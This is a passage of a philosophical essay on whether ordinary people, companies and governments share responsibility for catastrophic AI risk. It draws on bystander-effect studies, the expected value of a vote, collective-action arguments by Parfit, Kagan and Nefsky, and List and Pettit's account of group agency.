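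The comparison works better if the patient is her six-year-old son, because then she can't sign without reading and say the risk was hers to take. AI risk is similar because mistakes endanger other people's children too, so reading before agreeing is more like a duty than just a sensible habit. The mother can at least take her son to another hospital, but the public has no such option.

A passenger on a train has even less to do. He doesn't need to inspect the brakes or check the driver's licence before boarding, but if he smells smoke, he has to tell someone. Not being a railway engineer would be a poor excuse for staying quiet. His duty is the easiest of the three to accept because it is small and requires almost no effort until something goes wrong.

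Most signs of trouble with AI are harder for the public to notice than smoke from a fire. They turn up inside companies, in test results and monitoring logs, and the public learns of them only if someone publishes them. A duty to step in isn't enough, because people who never check on those in charge won't know when they have failed. Somebody also has to keep checking and be able to raise an alarm that ordinary people will recognise.

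By September there were some signs of trouble. One was Coxon's resignation. Another, which Rhodes points to, was that everyone with power over AI said somebody else had it. The companies said only the government could slow them down, the government said the market would set the pace, and both said they couldn't stop because of China. When each defers to someone else, the public has good reason to think nobody is dealing with the risks.

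### "I have a right not to bother"

In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have no duty to vote, since they can serve the common good in other ways, such as by being good doctors or parents. He adds that people who do vote have a duty not to vote badly. Even Australia, which fines people for failing to vote, does not check whether they thought about their choice.

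Brennan is right about most votes. But some rights exist partly for the sake of other people, and it is harder to justify not using those. Parents have a right to decide about their child's medical treatment, for example, and a parent who declines to decide has done something wrong. The right to a say over a risk to everyone's life is partly of this kind. The case for having to use it is weaker than in the parent's situation, because a citizen shares the decision with millions of others and the parent may be the only one there to make it.

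The second half of Brennan's view is a stronger objection to the idea that everyone must state a probability of extinction than to a duty to check on those in charge. If most people haven't studied the subject, urging them all to give a number will produce many bad estimates. But people can notice that a company has broken a promise, or that a regulator won't publish its rules, without knowing how a neural network works.

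### The cost of finding out

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters often have good reason to stay ignorant, because becoming informed takes time and one vote almost never changes the result. Suppose a better AI policy would cut a woman's own chance of dying by one percentage point, she values her life at $10 million, and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election. Studying the candidates' AI policies is then worth about one cent to her, which is less than her time is worth.

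The calculation counts only her own life, and the result changes greatly when she includes everyone else's. It also shows only that staying ignorant is in her interest, not that it is permissible, since duties often require people to give up more than they get back. Fare-dodging is also in a person's interest if inspectors are rare enough, but that doesn't make it permissible.

As a prediction, though, Downs's argument is hard to dismiss. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that about 300 people came to a London protest in February 2026, then the largest ever held by PauseAI, an international group campaigning on extinction risk. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. This fits Downs's argument, since the townspeople could see what they were objecting to and each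 signature counted for something. They may also just have cared more about their own town. Any arrangement that needs every adult to study AI in their spare time will probably fail, whether or not they have a duty to do so.

Downs thought voters would cope by relying on people who had already gathered the information, such as parties, newspapers and well-informed friends. Voters who do this are choosing whom to trust, as they would choose a surgeon, instead of weighing the evidence themselves. It is the only way to cope with the number of things that might kill us. Besides AI, there are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and several others. If it took 100 hours to form a rough view of each, ten of them would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, and the facts would have changed by then.

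Nobody can be obliged to follow every risk closely, but people needn't divide their attention equally. It makes sense to focus on large dangers where the people in charge have a reason to be less than frank. Asteroids are a real danger, but the astronomers who track them have little reason to play down what they find. AI companies have such a reason, because they make money from the technology they are assessing. A person might also be justified in leaving AI to others and working on malaria instead, provided that enough people are in fact watching AI.

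### Shouldn't a layperson be modest?

If people who have spent decades on machine learning can't agree about the danger, a dentist who has read two articles should probably not be confident either way. This is the main reason to reject the idea that everyone has a duty to work out the probability for themselves.

Experts' biases are a weak reason for laypeople to trust their own judgment instead. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that counting experts is a poor substitute for evidence, because experts have the same mental biases as everyone else. But a dentist has those biases too, and knows less about machine learning, so she has more reason to doubt her own judgment than theirs.

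An individual has good reason to defer to experts on how likely a catastrophe is, but not on how much risk is worth running. Experts can also leave out questions that matter to other people. Nextgov's *Experts alone can't handle AI* (2023) quotes Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society, as saying that if societies don't ask the questions people care about, the science won't produce the right answers for them. Its example is the gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, which worked, but many of the people who needed it couldn't afford it. A patient could have raised the question of price without knowing any genetics.

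Even if the dentist defers to experts, she still has to decide which ones to believe, and that is difficult. If she doesn't look into the choice, she will tend to believe the ones she has seen on television.

### Everyone's job is nobody's job

If eight billion people share a duty, each can assume that somebody else is seeing to it. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this on a small scale in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students at New York University sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about the strains of college life. Only one microphone worked at a time, so they couldn't confer. One of the voices was a recording of a man who said he sometimes had seizures. Later he began to choke, stammer and ask for help.

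Some students believed that only they could hear him. Others believed that either one or four other students were also listening, though those voices were recordings too. The table gives the share who went for help before the seizure ended, and the chance that at least one person would have gone if all the listeners had been real and had behaved the same way.

| Listeners, including the student | Each student's rate of helping | Chance that at least one helps |
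|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

The last column is simple arithmetic. With five listeners, the chance that nobody helps is 0.69⁵, or about 16%. So each student became much less likely to act as the group grew, but the man on the intercom would have been about as likely to get help with five listeners as with one. Many of the students who stayed put had trembling hands, and Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide what to do, rather than being callous.

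Later research is less bleak. *The Bystander-Effect* (Peter Fischer and colleagues, 2011) combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that other people's presence reduced helping on average, but less so when the emergency was dangerous. People seem to recognise a dangerous emergency faster, and a crowd can make it safer to step in. *Would I Be Helped?* (Richard Philpot and colleagues, 2020) analysed security footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander did something to help in about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when the crowd was larger.

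This is only limited reassurance about AI. A man having a seizure needs just one person to call an ambulance, but it takes more than one letter to get a law passed. When a result depends on a great many people acting, a fall from 85% to 31% in each person's willingness to act is a serious loss, and extra bystanders don't make up for it if the number needed grows with the crowd. AI risk also usually involves no visible victim or fight to break up, which is what made people in the footage step in. However, people's behaviour during a few minutes among strangers is weak evidence of what citizens will do over several years, when they have time to organise and assign specific jobs.

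### Staying silent because others do

The students on the intercom couldn't see how anyone else was reacting. People usually can, and that may make them even less likely to act. In another experiment, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each student had been as likely to report it as those who sat alone, the figure would have been 98%. When a student sat with two actors who shrugged and went on writing, only one in ten reported it. Some of those who kept quiet decided that the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour.

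This group did worse than a single person would have, unlike the group on the intercom. Each student looked at the others to judge whether the smoke was dangerous, saw calm faces, and put on a calm face too, which the others then saw. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Most people in a group privately doubt something, but each takes the others' silence as a sign that the others have no doubts.

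Something similar seems to have happened with AI. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, asked public figures to endorse it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he reported that most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. Politicians have many reasons not to endorse such a book, but an official who praises it privately and says nothing publicly adds to the impression that no one is worried. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, wrote in *AI 185 preference cascade* that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation turned this into an avalanche. If people had only just come to believe this, the belief would probably have spread more slowly.

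If the problem is that people hide their worry, then telling them what others think should help, even if nobody learns anything new about AI. *The perpetual technological cage* reproduces a public statement against rushing to superintelligence. The statement's declared aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed the rush, meaning that everybody would know this and know that everybody else knew it. Wiblin's first piece of advice is likewise that people tell friends and colleagues candidly about their concerns. He adds that somebody is paying for networks of fake accounts that attack AI regulation, so people who judge public opinion from social media may mistake those accounts for real opposition.

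But people who say nothing aren't always secretly worried. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, human extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100. The participants had just read about the danger, so the low score can't be explained by their not having heard of it. Some may have found it too remote or too large to do anything about, and some presumably didn't believe it. The study took place before September, and the score may well be higher now.

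It is risky to assume that a quiet public agrees with the campaigners or with the companies. Saying what they think takes people little effort, and they can do it without deciding how likely extinction is. Those who aren't worried should speak up too, because otherwise their friends will hear only from people who are.

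## Can one person be responsible when one person makes almost no difference?

A woman who thinks AI companies are taking too much risk can tell her friends, write to her senator and vote accordingly, but the companies will almost certainly train the same models whether or not she does. It seems odd to give her a duty to prevent something she can't prevent, and nearly everyone else could make the same excuse.

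Philosophers have mostly argued about this excuse in connection with climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday afternoon. The planet will warm whether or not he goes, and if nobody else burned any fuel, his drive wouldn't warm it. Nobody will trace a storm or a drought to that drive. He considers several moral principles and finds none that justifies forbidding it. For example, he rejects a rule against doing anything that would be disastrous if everyone did it, because that rule would also forbid professional baseball. If everyone played baseball all day, nobody would grow food.

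Sinnott-Armstrong thinks people do have a duty here, but a political one. He writes that it is better "to enjoy your Sunday driving while working to change the law" so that such drives become illegal. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong still defended such drives 13 years later in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018).

Most of what an ordinary person can do about AI is political, and Freiman (2023) argues in *Is It All For Nothing?* that political action is usually just as futile as skipping the drive. A protest would have achieved the same without you, and although marking a ballot takes minutes, working out whom to vote for takes hours or days. Freiman takes no position on whether people have a duty to skip the drive or to act politically, but he argues that anyone who excuses the drive because it changes nothing must also excuse not voting. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would excuse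 ordinary people from almost everything they could do about it.

### A thousand torturers

Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no noticeable harm by itself. *My Emissions Make No Difference* (Sandberg, 2011) retells an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that sends a thousandth of an electric current to every victim. All the victims end up in severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. If "I made no difference" were a good excuse, all thousand torturers could use it, so Parfit rejected it.

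Parfit showed that we can't work out each person's responsibility by giving every member of a group an equal share of what the group does. Suppose four rescuers can save 100 trapped miners. I could be one of the four, but if I don't join, somebody else will take my place, and I could save ten other miners on my own. By equal shares, I would get credit for 25 lives if I joined the four and only ten if I didn't. On this view I should join, even though ten people would then die needlessly. Whatever is wrong with pressing the torturer's button, we can't work out what people should do without asking what would happen if they did something else.

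Parfit's principle also fits some people better than others. An engineer who helps train a dangerous model is contributing to work that may harm people. Most of the public aren't contributing in this way. They are closer to the people in *Drops of Water*, another of Parfit's examples. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people at its edge each have a pint of water. Any water they give will be carried to the men in a cart and shared equally, so one pint gives each man about one extra drop, which he won't notice. If everyone keeps their pint for that reason, the men get nothing. Something has gone wrong, but it is harder to say what any one person who kept their pint did wrong.

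### The lookout

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are responsible for what they do together if each of them means to play a part in it. A lookout took part in a burglary even if no police came by and the burglars never needed him. Kutz calls it "ethical solipsism" to consider only the separate effects of one's own actions. His account also covers good deeds, since someone who pours her pint of water into the cart as her part of a joint effort can later say "we did it".

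Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, objects that this doesn't help someone who is still deciding whether to pour and suspects that her pint is useless. If it is useless, it is hard to see why giving it away counts as doing her part. If it counts because it expresses concern for the men, she could keep the water and hold up a supportive banner instead.

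Nefsky similarly argues against the simpler view that anyone who adds to the total has taken part. In her example, two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has $5, another has $10 and a third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars with their $15, and adding the quarter would not buy a fourth. Nobody would think the third passer-by had a moral reason to put in her quarter just to count as a participant.

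Kutz's account seems right about the lookout, who deserves some blame after the burglary, but that responsibility is backward-looking. The account is less useful for deciding what to do about a harm that people might still prevent, and it applies to few of the people who worry about AI. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe doesn't mean to take part in building superintelligence and may never have heard of it.

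### The twenty-fifth chicken

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, attacks the excuse differently, by arguing that one person's act can make a difference. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most sales don't change his order, but every 25th sale makes him order another crate, and the farm raises and kills 25 more birds.

A customer doesn't know whether she is the 25th. She has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so on average she causes one, the same as if the butcher ordered a new bird after every sale. Her purchase will probably have no effect, but that doesn't excuse her any more than the likelihood of missing excuses someone who fires a gun into a crowd.

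Philosophers disagree about how widely this argument applies. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that it doesn't work for the usual examples. If there is enough slack between the shop and the farm, the chance that one purchase changes production may be much smaller than 1 in 25. Some harms may have no trigger. Kagan describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, whose victim can't feel the difference between 777 and 778 switches being on, and he admits that such cases need a more complicated answer. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, denies that every collective problem has a trigger.

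These objections matter less for elections, which do have a trigger. One more vote can turn a tie into a win, and nothing between the voter and the result cancels out its effect.

### What is one vote worth?

Suppose the ten households vote on whether to replace the cracked boiler, and replacing it requires six votes. A resident's vote decides the outcome if exactly five of the other nine households are in favor. If each of those nine is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is about one in four. The chance of casting the deciding vote in a national election is far smaller, but the result affects many more people.

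Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used forecasts from a week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide it. For each state, they multiplied the probability that the winner would need that state by the probability that, if so, its vote would be tied. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

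Suppose that in a future election with the same odds, one candidate's AI policy would cut every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. Across 340 million people, that would save 340,000 lives in expectation. Since one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, a vote for that candidate would save about 0.006 of a life, or one life for every 176 votes. At the odds in New Mexico, it would be one life for every 29 votes. Downs's voter found that studying AI policy was worth about a cent when she counted only her own life, but it is worth far more if she counts everyone's.

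I invented nothing in the odds, but the 0.1 points is made up, and it carries the result.

If the policy cut the risk by only 0.001 points, it would take about 17,600 votes to save a life. The calculation also assumes that the candidate would keep the promise and that the policy would work.

*Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* counts a tie-breaking vote as worth half the difference between the candidates, because if officials would settle a tie by tossing a coin, the better candidate might have won anyway. This correction doubles the number of votes per life, from 176 to 353.

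### Are the odds really that good?

Jason Brennan, who denies that citizens have a duty to vote, has published a far smaller estimate of a vote's value. He imagined a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public, in an election with about 122 million voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting her. One vote for her then has an expected value of about $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰, which is effectively zero.

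This result comes from treating each vote as the flip of a coin whose bias we know exactly. With 122 million voters, the candidate's share would almost always land within 0.02 percentage points of 50.5%, so a tie would be practically impossible. But no pollster knows the electorate that precisely. If instead 130 million people vote and the candidate's share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%, there are 13 million possible totals, one of which is a tie, so the chance of a tie is 1 in 13 million.

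Toby Ord gives a more general proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). He assumes that the probabilities of the possible vote shares rise to a single peak and fall on either side. Then, unless the result is a foregone conclusion, one voter's chance of deciding an election can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. As the electorate grows, that chance shrinks about as fast as the number of people affected rises, so the two roughly cancel out.

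### What if she votes for the wrong candidate?

Brennan has a better reply in *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2020). ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time.) If a vote for one party is like giving $5,000 to charity, he asks, isn't a vote for the other like stealing $5,000? He thinks most voters are so badly informed that they should expect to do harm as often as good.

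The calculation can account for the chance that a voter picks the worse candidate. If a voter picks the better candidate 60% of the time, 60 out of 100 votes do good and the other 40 do equal harm, which leaves a net 20 good votes. The table uses the 1 in 60 million odds and leaves out the correction for ties.

| Cut in each American's risk of death | Expected lives saved | Votes per life if the voter is certainly right | Votes per life if she is right 60% of the time |
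|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 340,000 | 176 | 882 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 34,000 | 1,765 | 8,824 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 3,400 | 17,647 | 88,235 |

If a voter is right half the time, her vote is worth nothing on average, and if she is right less often than that, she should not vote. So Brennan's reply shows that the value of a vote depends on how well the voter has judged, not that votes are worthless. That is a reason to learn something before voting, or to abstain.

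How much she ought to learn is less clear. Suppose a charity could save a life for $5,000. Even in the table's top row, a vote that is certainly right does as much good as giving that charity $28, and going from a coin toss to being right 60% of the time adds as much good as giving it less than $6. That wouldn't justify a weekend of study. But the table counts only Americans. If the policy protected all eight billion people equally, her vote would do about 24 times as much good, and a weekend might be well spent. The amount of study justified could be anything from a few minutes' thought to several days' work, depending on numbers that nobody knows.

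Freiman would say that the chance is too small to create a duty, just as a licensed pilot may fly a helicopter for fun even though she might crash into a school assembly. On this view, a family may likewise spend the weekend at the beach instead of studying candidates. But a small probability is a good reason to ignore something only when the stakes aren't enormous, and the flight is permissible partly because its expected harm is so low. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 100 people, the expected harm would be a ten-millionth of a death. The vote in the top row is worth more than 50,000 times as much.

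### Helping without deciding

Few voters turn out because they expect a tie. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) thinks they are right to believe that their votes help anyway. In her view, an act can make real progress towards a result even if it doesn't determine whether that result happens.

*The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) gives two conditions for one person's act to help bring about a collective result. It must be possible that the result won't happen, partly because too few people act, and also possible that it will happen, partly because enough do. Suppose passengers are bailing out a sinking ship with buckets. Each bucketful helps if the ship could still be either lost or saved. But if infallible pumps are going to start just in time, the bucketfuls are useless, even if the passengers finish bailing before the pumps start.

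A letter to a senator about an AI bill meets both conditions if the bill might pass with enough public support and might fail without it. The letter doesn't meet both if the senator has already promised the party leader how they will vote and won't break that promise, and every other vote is also certain.

Nefsky also thinks the resulting duty is what Kant called imperfect, meaning that people must do enough over time but needn't act at every opportunity. She therefore agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that the drive on that Sunday isn't wrong. But someone who drives for fun every Sunday for 30 years, and never does anything else about the climate, may still have failed in her duty. This view suits politics well, because ignoring one petition about AI isn't wrong, but ignoring the subject for a decade is harder to excuse.

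Nefsky's account is weakest on how much such help matters. She criticises the expected-value answer because it sometimes yields reasons so slight that a little convenience would outweigh them, but Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by the same standard. If a letter has no chance of changing anything, it is hard to say why helping in Nefsky's sense should matter more than an evening off. Expected value at least gives a way to measure how much the help matters, while Nefsky gives a sensible way to judge whether someone has done enough.

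### Bystanders with buttons

Budolfson imagines people caught in a stampede that is killing others. Anyone who stops running will be trampled. But each person has a button, and if more than half of them press theirs, everyone falls painlessly asleep and the stampede ends. Budolfson thinks everyone has to press the button, though nobody has to stop running. He uses this to defend the view that people have a duty to support climate policy but no duty to cut their own emissions. Freiman replies that Budolfson never gives the odds that one press will matter, and that an informed vote takes much longer than pressing a button.

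Most people don't contribute to AI risk the way drivers contribute to climate change. A driver emits carbon dioxide herself, and if all drivers stopped, emissions would fall. A retired teacher who has never used a chatbot adds nothing to the risk of losing control of one, so she has no habit to give up. The actions anyone can ask of her are mostly political, such as voting, writing, protesting or supporting people who do. Her effort may also achieve more than a climate campaigner's, because a law on frontier AI has to change the behavior of only a few companies, while a law on emissions has to reach almost every household.

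*The future of AI in our hands?* (Persson and Hedlund, 2021) compares responsibility for AI with responsibility for climate change. Much of the argument about climate is over who should deal with harm that people have already caused, whereas the paper is about steering AI before the harm happens. Persson and Hedlund therefore suggest giving more responsibility to those who create the risk, mostly companies, governments and people who work on AI. Responsibility also depends on ability, since nobody can have a duty to do what they can't do.

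This doesn't excuse other people. Persson and Hedlund point out that ability can grow, and that it makes little sense to give people responsibility while denying them influence. A Kenyan can't vote in an American election, so the calculation above doesn't apply to her. If she has a responsibility to help steer AI, someone should give her a way to do it.

### Does it help to stop using AI?

Some people could stop using AI products from companies that behave badly. Persson and Hedlund ask whether consumers have a duty to avoid such products, and note that this could mean paying more for something else.

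Sandberg's example of a flight from Stockholm to Paris shows why one person's refusal may do little. Websites attribute 250 kg of carbon dioxide to each passenger for the round trip, but that is just the plane's total divided by the average number of passengers. The plane will fly whether or not one passenger goes, and somebody else may take the seat. Similarly, a company has already trained a model by the time the public can refuse to use it. If the company is short of computing power, it can sell the capacity one person doesn't use to another customer.

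A customer who cancels a $20-a-month subscription costs the company $240 a year, and ten million such customers would cost it $2.4 billion. By Kagan's reasoning, she has a small chance of being the customer whose departure makes the company postpone a project. But Budolfson's point about slack applies here too, since investors may cover the loss. Someone on a free plan has even less power. Her departure might save the company the money it spends answering her questions, although it would also have one fewer user to mention to investors.

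A customer may do more good by switching to a more careful company than by giving up AI altogether, because switching rewards one competitor at another's expense. But she has to judge which company is more careful, and she can get that wrong, just as a voter can.

A company also can't tell from a canceled subscription whether the customer feared extinction or just disliked the answers. The people in Pennsylvania who stopped a data centre had the advantage of a petition that stated what they wanted and concerned a particular project that could still be stopped. A customer who leaves should at least say why. If ten thousand customers left in the same week and gave the same reason, the company would be much less likely to misread them, but somebody would have to organise them.

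## How is responsibility divided between individuals and institutions?

Ten thousand unhappy customers can't hold a vote or agree on a letter until somebody organises them, while the company they are unhappy with can do both within days. Society has the same problem as the customers, so it can't negotiate with AI companies and governments over how to divide the work of responding to AI. When people say that all three share responsibility, it helps to ask which of them can be responsible for anything before asking how much responsibility each has.

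### Can a company be at fault when nobody in it is?

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, and almost two hundred people died. An official inquiry found that the operating company had been extremely careless about safety, yet nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) takes this example from the philosopher Philip Pettit and asks whether the company itself could bear responsibility beyond that of the people who worked for it.

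List points out that a loose collection of people isn't responsible for a harm just because it would be convenient to have somebody to hold to account. For example, if too many pedestrians happen to converge on a town centre and a crush follows that nobody could have foreseen, people may get hurt although no one did anything wrong. The pedestrians are also too loose a collection to be at fault as a group.

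List therefore sets out three conditions that anyone, human or not, must meet to be responsible for a choice. They must be able to judge whether the choice is right and act on that judgement, they must have the information they need or be able to get it, and they must control what they do. Adults normally meet these conditions, while a crowd of pedestrians probably meets none of them. A company can meet them all if the people who run it have set it up well enough.

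AI companies largely meet the information requirement, since they know more about their unreleased models than anyone else. It is less clear that they have enough control, because they say they can't slow down while their rivals carry on. But List requires only that a company could have chosen differently, and competition makes stopping expensive, not impossible. Anthropic did choose differently when it initially kept Mythos from the general public.

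### Three directors vote on a pause

List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some companies and states are group agents, meaning organised groups that can form decisions and act on them as one body. A sceptic will say that "the company decided" is just shorthand for what some people in it decided. List and Pettit base their case partly on a puzzle about voting.

Suppose a board of three must decide whether to pause work on a new AI system. The directors agree that the company should pause if the system is dangerous and a pause would be useful, and otherwise carry on. Director C thinks the system is safe, but that a pause would be useful if it were dangerous.

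| Director | Is the system dangerous? | Would a pause be useful? | Should the company pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on every question, its decisions will be inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. The minutes will record that the system is dangerous, that a pause would help, and that the company won't pause. A regulator who asked the board for its reasons would get an incoherent answer.

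The board could vote only on the two reasons and derive the decision from them, in which case the company would pause even though two of the three directors oppose it. Or it could vote only on the pause, in which case the company would carry on. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, adds that a group can also keep its vote on the conclusion and overrule its vote on one of the reasons. The board would then have to record, for example, that the system is safe, which only C believes. The board needs a rule for choosing between these options, and the directors' opinions about the system don't provide one.

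Pettit describes a case where a group's decision goes against the views of all its members. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker thinks a different one of these conditions is unmet and the other two are met. Each condition therefore gets a 2–1 majority, so voting on the conditions separately commits them to a sacrifice that none of them wants.

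Pettit thinks a board would face this problem even if it never voted on reasons, because its past decisions will eventually dictate the answer to a new question. Suppose a board resolves in March not to release any model that fails a certain safety test, and in September its best model fails. If most of the directors now want to release it, the board must either break its own rule or overrule the majority. If it keeps the rule, the company's decision can't be explained by what its directors want at the time alone.

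Saying that the company has a mind is a further step. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the puzzle and finds no support for this step. On that view, the puzzle shows only that majority voting can't be relied on to be as consistent as we expect a person to be, which is a problem for whoever designs the voting rules. Persson and Hedlund also doubt that companies can be responsible "in a deeper sense", but they treat companies as responsible because courts and ordinary people already do and the practice works.

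The disagreement about minds matters little for AI risk, because all sides can accept that a change in the rules could make the board pause when it otherwise wouldn't, even if no director changes their mind. The people who write the rules therefore bear some responsibility for what the board does. They also have to expect some directors to vote dishonestly. For example, if the board votes only on the reasons for a pause, director B can block it by pretending to think the system is safe.

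### What the directors still owe

List thinks that blaming a company doesn't excuse everyone who works there. He argues that people can be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, as managers do, for authorising them, as directors, shareholders and even regulators do, or for designing the organisation, as founders do. But he sees no reason to expect that these individual shares will always add up to the company's responsibility.

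If people are responsible only for the difference they make, a group can make a harmful decision for which no member is responsible. Suppose a board of nine votes 7–2 to release a dangerous model. Removing any one of the seven votes would not have changed the result, so nobody on the board would be responsible. List suggests asking instead whether a vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough to carry the motion. Five votes were enough, and every vote in a set of five is necessary to that set. Each of the seven votes belongs to such a set, so on this test all seven directors are responsible.

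To prevent cases like the ferry, List also proposes that a powerful organisation in a high-stakes field should have to show, before it is licensed to operate, that it has procedures that make it fit to be held responsible. If the ferry company had no such procedures, it should not have been running ferries. An AI company might have to show who can halt a training run, which test results that person sees, and what happens when an engineer objects. Because the proposal licenses the company instead of the model, a government could use it before training starts, when most existing laws give the government little to act on. However, a company can have excellent procedures and still make a reckless decision.

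Even if companies can have duties like a person's, List doesn't think they are entitled to a person's freedoms. He thinks companies have no experiences and so don't matter for their own sake, and that they should have rights, such as the right to own property, only where this serves people. If he is right, a law that stops a company from training a model has to be fair to its staff, its investors and everyone else, but lawmakers don't also need to weigh the company's own liberty.

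### Humanity has no board

Humanity has no directors, minutes or way of voting. It is an unorganised group, much more like pedestrians than a ferry company, so it can't be responsible for anything under List's conditions.

The philosopher Virginia Held argues that even unorganised groups can sometimes be blamed. In an example from *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), a man is trapped in a collapsed building, and three passers-by who don't know each other could save him if they worked together. They can't agree on how to do it, and he dies. Held doesn't blame them for failing to follow a particular plan, since it wasn't obvious which plan was right. But she thinks they may be to blame for not forming a group that could choose one.

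This seems to fit AI well. People disagree about whether to slow AI down, and an individual can hardly be at fault for not carrying out a plan that nobody has agreed on. Perhaps humanity is at fault for not having created a body that can agree on one.

Held noticed that blame passes to a group's members differently depending on whether the group has a procedure for making decisions. If a company is responsible for a failure, it doesn't follow that a given employee is, because the decision also depended on the company's procedure. Three strangers have no procedure, so if they are responsible, it seems that each of them is. Applied to humanity, this reasoning has the troubling result that a farmer who has never heard of OpenAI is to blame for the lack of a world body on AI.

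Hans Bernhard Schmid, discussing Held's case, offers a way to avoid this. He argues that strangers can be to blame for failing to team up if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. The passers-by know they should be getting the man out, but the farmer does not know what people should be doing together about AI, and even those who follow the subject closely disagree about it. It is easier to know that someone accountable should be dealing with the question, but a person can know this and have no idea how to bring it about.

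In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins argues that only groups with enough structure can have duties, which rules out humanity as a whole. She also doubts that an individual can have a duty to do what only a group could do. If only an organised body could enforce a worldwide limit on AI training, and no such body exists, then nobody seems to have a duty to act. Collins's solution is that individuals may have a "collectivisation duty" to take steps towards creating a group that can.

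Suppose the building with the cracked boiler has no residents' meeting. No household can replace the boiler alone, and the residents can't replace it as a group because they have no way to make decisions. But any of them can knock on the other nine doors. A resident who does this and gets no answer has done at least part of what she owed, unlike one who stays in and complains that the building ought to sort itself out.

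Collins's view has the advantage over Held's of giving people something to do and requiring less of those who can do less. The farmer may owe nothing yet, while a diplomat who works on arms control may owe a great deal. But if nobody else is willing to organise, one person's steps may achieve nothing, and it is hard to say when she may stop trying. In later work, Collins (2019) argues that individuals have duties to signal that they are willing to coordinate with others. Signalling takes little effort and helps an organiser judge whether an attempt is worth making.

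Humanity is also better placed to act than the passers-by, because nearly everyone already belongs to a state, and states can sign treaties. Collins counts powerful and wealthy states among the groups that have duties, and thinks their citizens have duties as members. So most people need their governments to build a world body, rather than having to build one from nothing themselves. What citizens owe once they have elected a government is a separate question, and a country's duty doesn't settle what any particular citizen should do. Lawford-Smith (2012) argues in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions* that there are four general kinds of obligation, which pass from a group to its members in different ways.

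### Five ways to share out the work

Once it is clear who can have duties, the next question is how much each should do. Persson and Hedlund apply five principles from the climate change debate to guiding the development of AI. They consider companies, governments and individuals together as possible holders of this responsibility, rather than dividing it among institutions first and individuals afterwards.

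| Principle | What decides how much someone should do | Who should do more about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How much they would achieve | Big companies, influential international organisations, and rich and powerful governments |
| Equality | Everyone does the same, or whatever spreads AI's risks and benefits most evenly | Groups that now have little say |
| Desert | How much risk or potential benefit they create | Companies, governments and people who work with AI |
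| Need | How vulnerable they are to AI | Vulnerable people, or those most able to help them |
| Ability | Their knowledge, money, control and political influence | Companies, states and well-placed individuals |

Three of the principles mostly make the same people responsible, but for different reasons, and those reasons matter when someone objects. For example, a company can't object under the desert principle that it never asked for the responsibility, because it chose to create the risk.

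A division of responsibility that looks efficient will still fail if the people who have to live with it think it is grossly unfair. This is a reason to involve ordinary people, even if experts and officials would work faster without them.

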